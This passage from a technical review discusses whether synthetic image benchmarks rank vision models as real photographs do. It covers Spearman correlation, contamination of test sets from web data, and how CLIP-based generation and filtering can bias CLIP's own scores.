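To help someone choose a model, a benchmark only has to put the models in the right order, which *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats as the minimum requirement for a synthetic test. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

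where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If two neighbours in a list of four swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8.

For the 17 classifiers that Khan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 photographs and on GenSyn10, $\rho$ is about 0.95. The top three are the same on both. The agreement is weaker among classifiers with similar scores. MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3 differ by only 0.3 points on the photographs, but on the generated pictures MobileNetV2 falls from joint 11th to 15th and InceptionV3 rises from 14th to 11th.

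The generator's effect also varied between models. Seven networks, apparently trained only on CIFAR-10, lost 7.4 to 9.1 points on the generated images. Most of the others, which were first trained on a larger dataset, lost 1.8 to 4.3. Each model therefore needs its own baseline, rather than one average correction for all of them.

Model rankings also mostly held in other recent comparisons. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compares models' descriptions of street scenes with people's. The models agreed less with people on synthetic scenes than on photographs, but their ranking did not change. In *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing programs, the rankings stayed largely the same when the starting pictures came from FLUX.2 Dev instead of Qwen-Image.

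In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared how models rank on real and generated pictures. On finding road debris in drone pictures, four models scored lower on 200 generated pictures than on 76 real ones, but they ranked in the same order, and the top model stayed first when the researchers repeatedly resampled the pictures. On detecting traffic and pedestrians, four other models scored higher on generated pictures, but a different model ranked first and three of the six pairs of models changed order.

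The road-debris pictures started from real drone footage, and people checked every picture and drew the boxes around the debris. The traffic pictures came from a different generator and included too few small objects. That may explain the difference, but Zhi and colleagues warn that they cannot isolate a cause because the cases also differ in task and models. They also did not calculate the uncertainty of the traffic ranking.

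These results are encouraging for choosing the most accurate model, but less so for choosing the most robust one. GenSyn10's images vary in setting and viewpoint without isolating a shift, so the agreement concerns accuracy in general. A model can be the most accurate both with and without snow and still lose the most accuracy when snow is added. Checking a robustness ranking requires measuring how much accuracy many models lose on both real and generated snow, and CNS-Bench still lacks these measurements.

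### Contamination of the new sets

None of the nine sets is completely free of contamination. Five start from ImageNet photographs, a few of which have near-duplicates in LAION. A model that memorised an original might lose its advantage on that image after a strong edit, which would make the edit look more harmful than it is. The effect should be small, since removing matched validation photographs lowered one LAION model's score by only about 0.6 points.

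For pictures generated from text, the problem is less direct. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from LAION-2B, a part of LAION with two billion captioned images, and Geng and colleagues point out that its output cannot contain more information about LAION than LAION itself does. They cite a standard result called the data processing inequality. If $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

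where $I(X;Y)$ is the information that $Y$ carries about $X$. Here $X$ is the original collection, $Y$ the trained generator and $Z$ its pictures.

If Stable Diffusion draws a plunger on a badminton court, a CLIP model trained on LAION has probably seen both plungers and badminton courts, and only the combination may be new. Geng and colleagues suggest generating combinations that are missing from the generator's training data to make more useful training pictures. The same idea would suit a test set, whose builders could search LAION's captions for both words before choosing a prompt, though a caption may not mention everything in the picture.

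Once a test set is public, later web collections may include it. *What's in Common?* notes that this contamination is hard to avoid for any benchmark that is online. If a program generated the set, its builders can make new images by changing the random noise. Dünkel and colleagues also released their trained sliders, so others can generate new versions of CNS-Bench.

Using newly generated pictures removes sample contamination but not domain contamination, because a model may already have learned the generator's style from other pictures. This effect can be strong. After Khan and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on GenSyn10's training pictures, its accuracy on GenSyn10's test pictures rose from 84.7% to 98.7%, while its accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 93.7% to 52.0%. Generated pictures would make up a much smaller share of a web collection, so the effect there should be weaker,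 but comparisons should still state when each model's training data was collected.

### CLIP in the generator, the filter and the test

CLIP models are often evaluated on test sets that CLIP helped create. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to encode its prompts. LANCE and CNS-Bench use CLIP to discard unsuitable images, and ImageNet-D uses three CLIP models to select difficult ones. Using CLIP to generate or filter images should raise its scores, while selecting images it fails on should lower them. ImageNet-D probably has both biases, and its published scores are not enough to separate them.

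Filtering can make equally accurate models score differently. Suppose a CLIP model and another model each classify 850 of 1,000 valid pictures correctly, and a CLIP-based filter discards 120 of the pictures. If CLIP misclassified 80 of those 120 and the other model only 30, CLIP scores 92.0% (810 of 880) on the remaining pictures and the other model scores 86.4% (760 of 880).

The CNS-Bench scores show no clear advantage for CLIP on unshifted pictures. The CLIP model in the table above scores 11.7 points higher on them than on ImageNet, and the two ViT-B/16 networks with similar ImageNet accuracy score 10.2 and 12.3 points higher. On the strongest shifts, however, CLIP loses only 5 points and DINOv2 only 6. The filter uses these two kinds of model, so it may have removed many of the pictures they would have failed on. But both were also trained on large, varied collections, and smaller CLIP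 models lose more (10 points for ViT-B/32 and 14 for the ResNet-50 version). The filter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

CLIP's results in sorting pictures by weather are another sign that generated weather suits it. When Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort 500 real weather photographs into snow, rain and fog, it left 129 unsorted. The same method sorted their generated pictures correctly almost every time. Strong, unmixed weather may be easier for any model to recognise, but the captions used for sorting also closely match the text used to train the sliders. Comparing scores on the same pictures filtered once with CLIP and once with an unrelated model would show how much the choice of filter matters.
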